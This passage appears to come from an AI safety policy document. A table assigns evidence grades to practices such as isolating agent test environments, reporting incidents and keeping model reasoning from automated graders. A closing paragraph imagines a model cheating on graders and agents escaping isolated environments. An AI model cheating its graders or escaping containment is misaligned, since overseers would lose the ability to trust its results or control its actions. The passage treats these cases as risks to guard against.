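| Practice | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check network isolation before testing agents | Consensus, no grade | Cheap, and the opposite advice is absurd |
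| Report incidents and near misses | Consensus, no grade | Cheap if regulators do not punish honest reports, and it produces evidence for other entries |
| Keep reasoning from automated graders | Graded, low certainty | Developers can test it on each new model |
| Restrict the biology help that novices can get from a model | Graded, low certainty | Hong and colleagues' trial measures part of the risk, but with older models |
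| Pause training when dangerous capabilities appear | Outside panel first | Very expensive, and the drafters must define the capabilities |
| Notify other developers before a release | Not ready | It had the lowest agreement in the 2023 survey, and the statement names no harm |

The treatment can change as evidence arrives. If a developer found that its newest model cheats just as openly when graders read its reasoning, the entry on graders would need a note for that model and perhaps a weaker recommendation. If several agents escaped from environments that had passed the isolation check, the check would still be worth making, but the drafters would have to recommend a second barrier and stop describing the first as sufficient.
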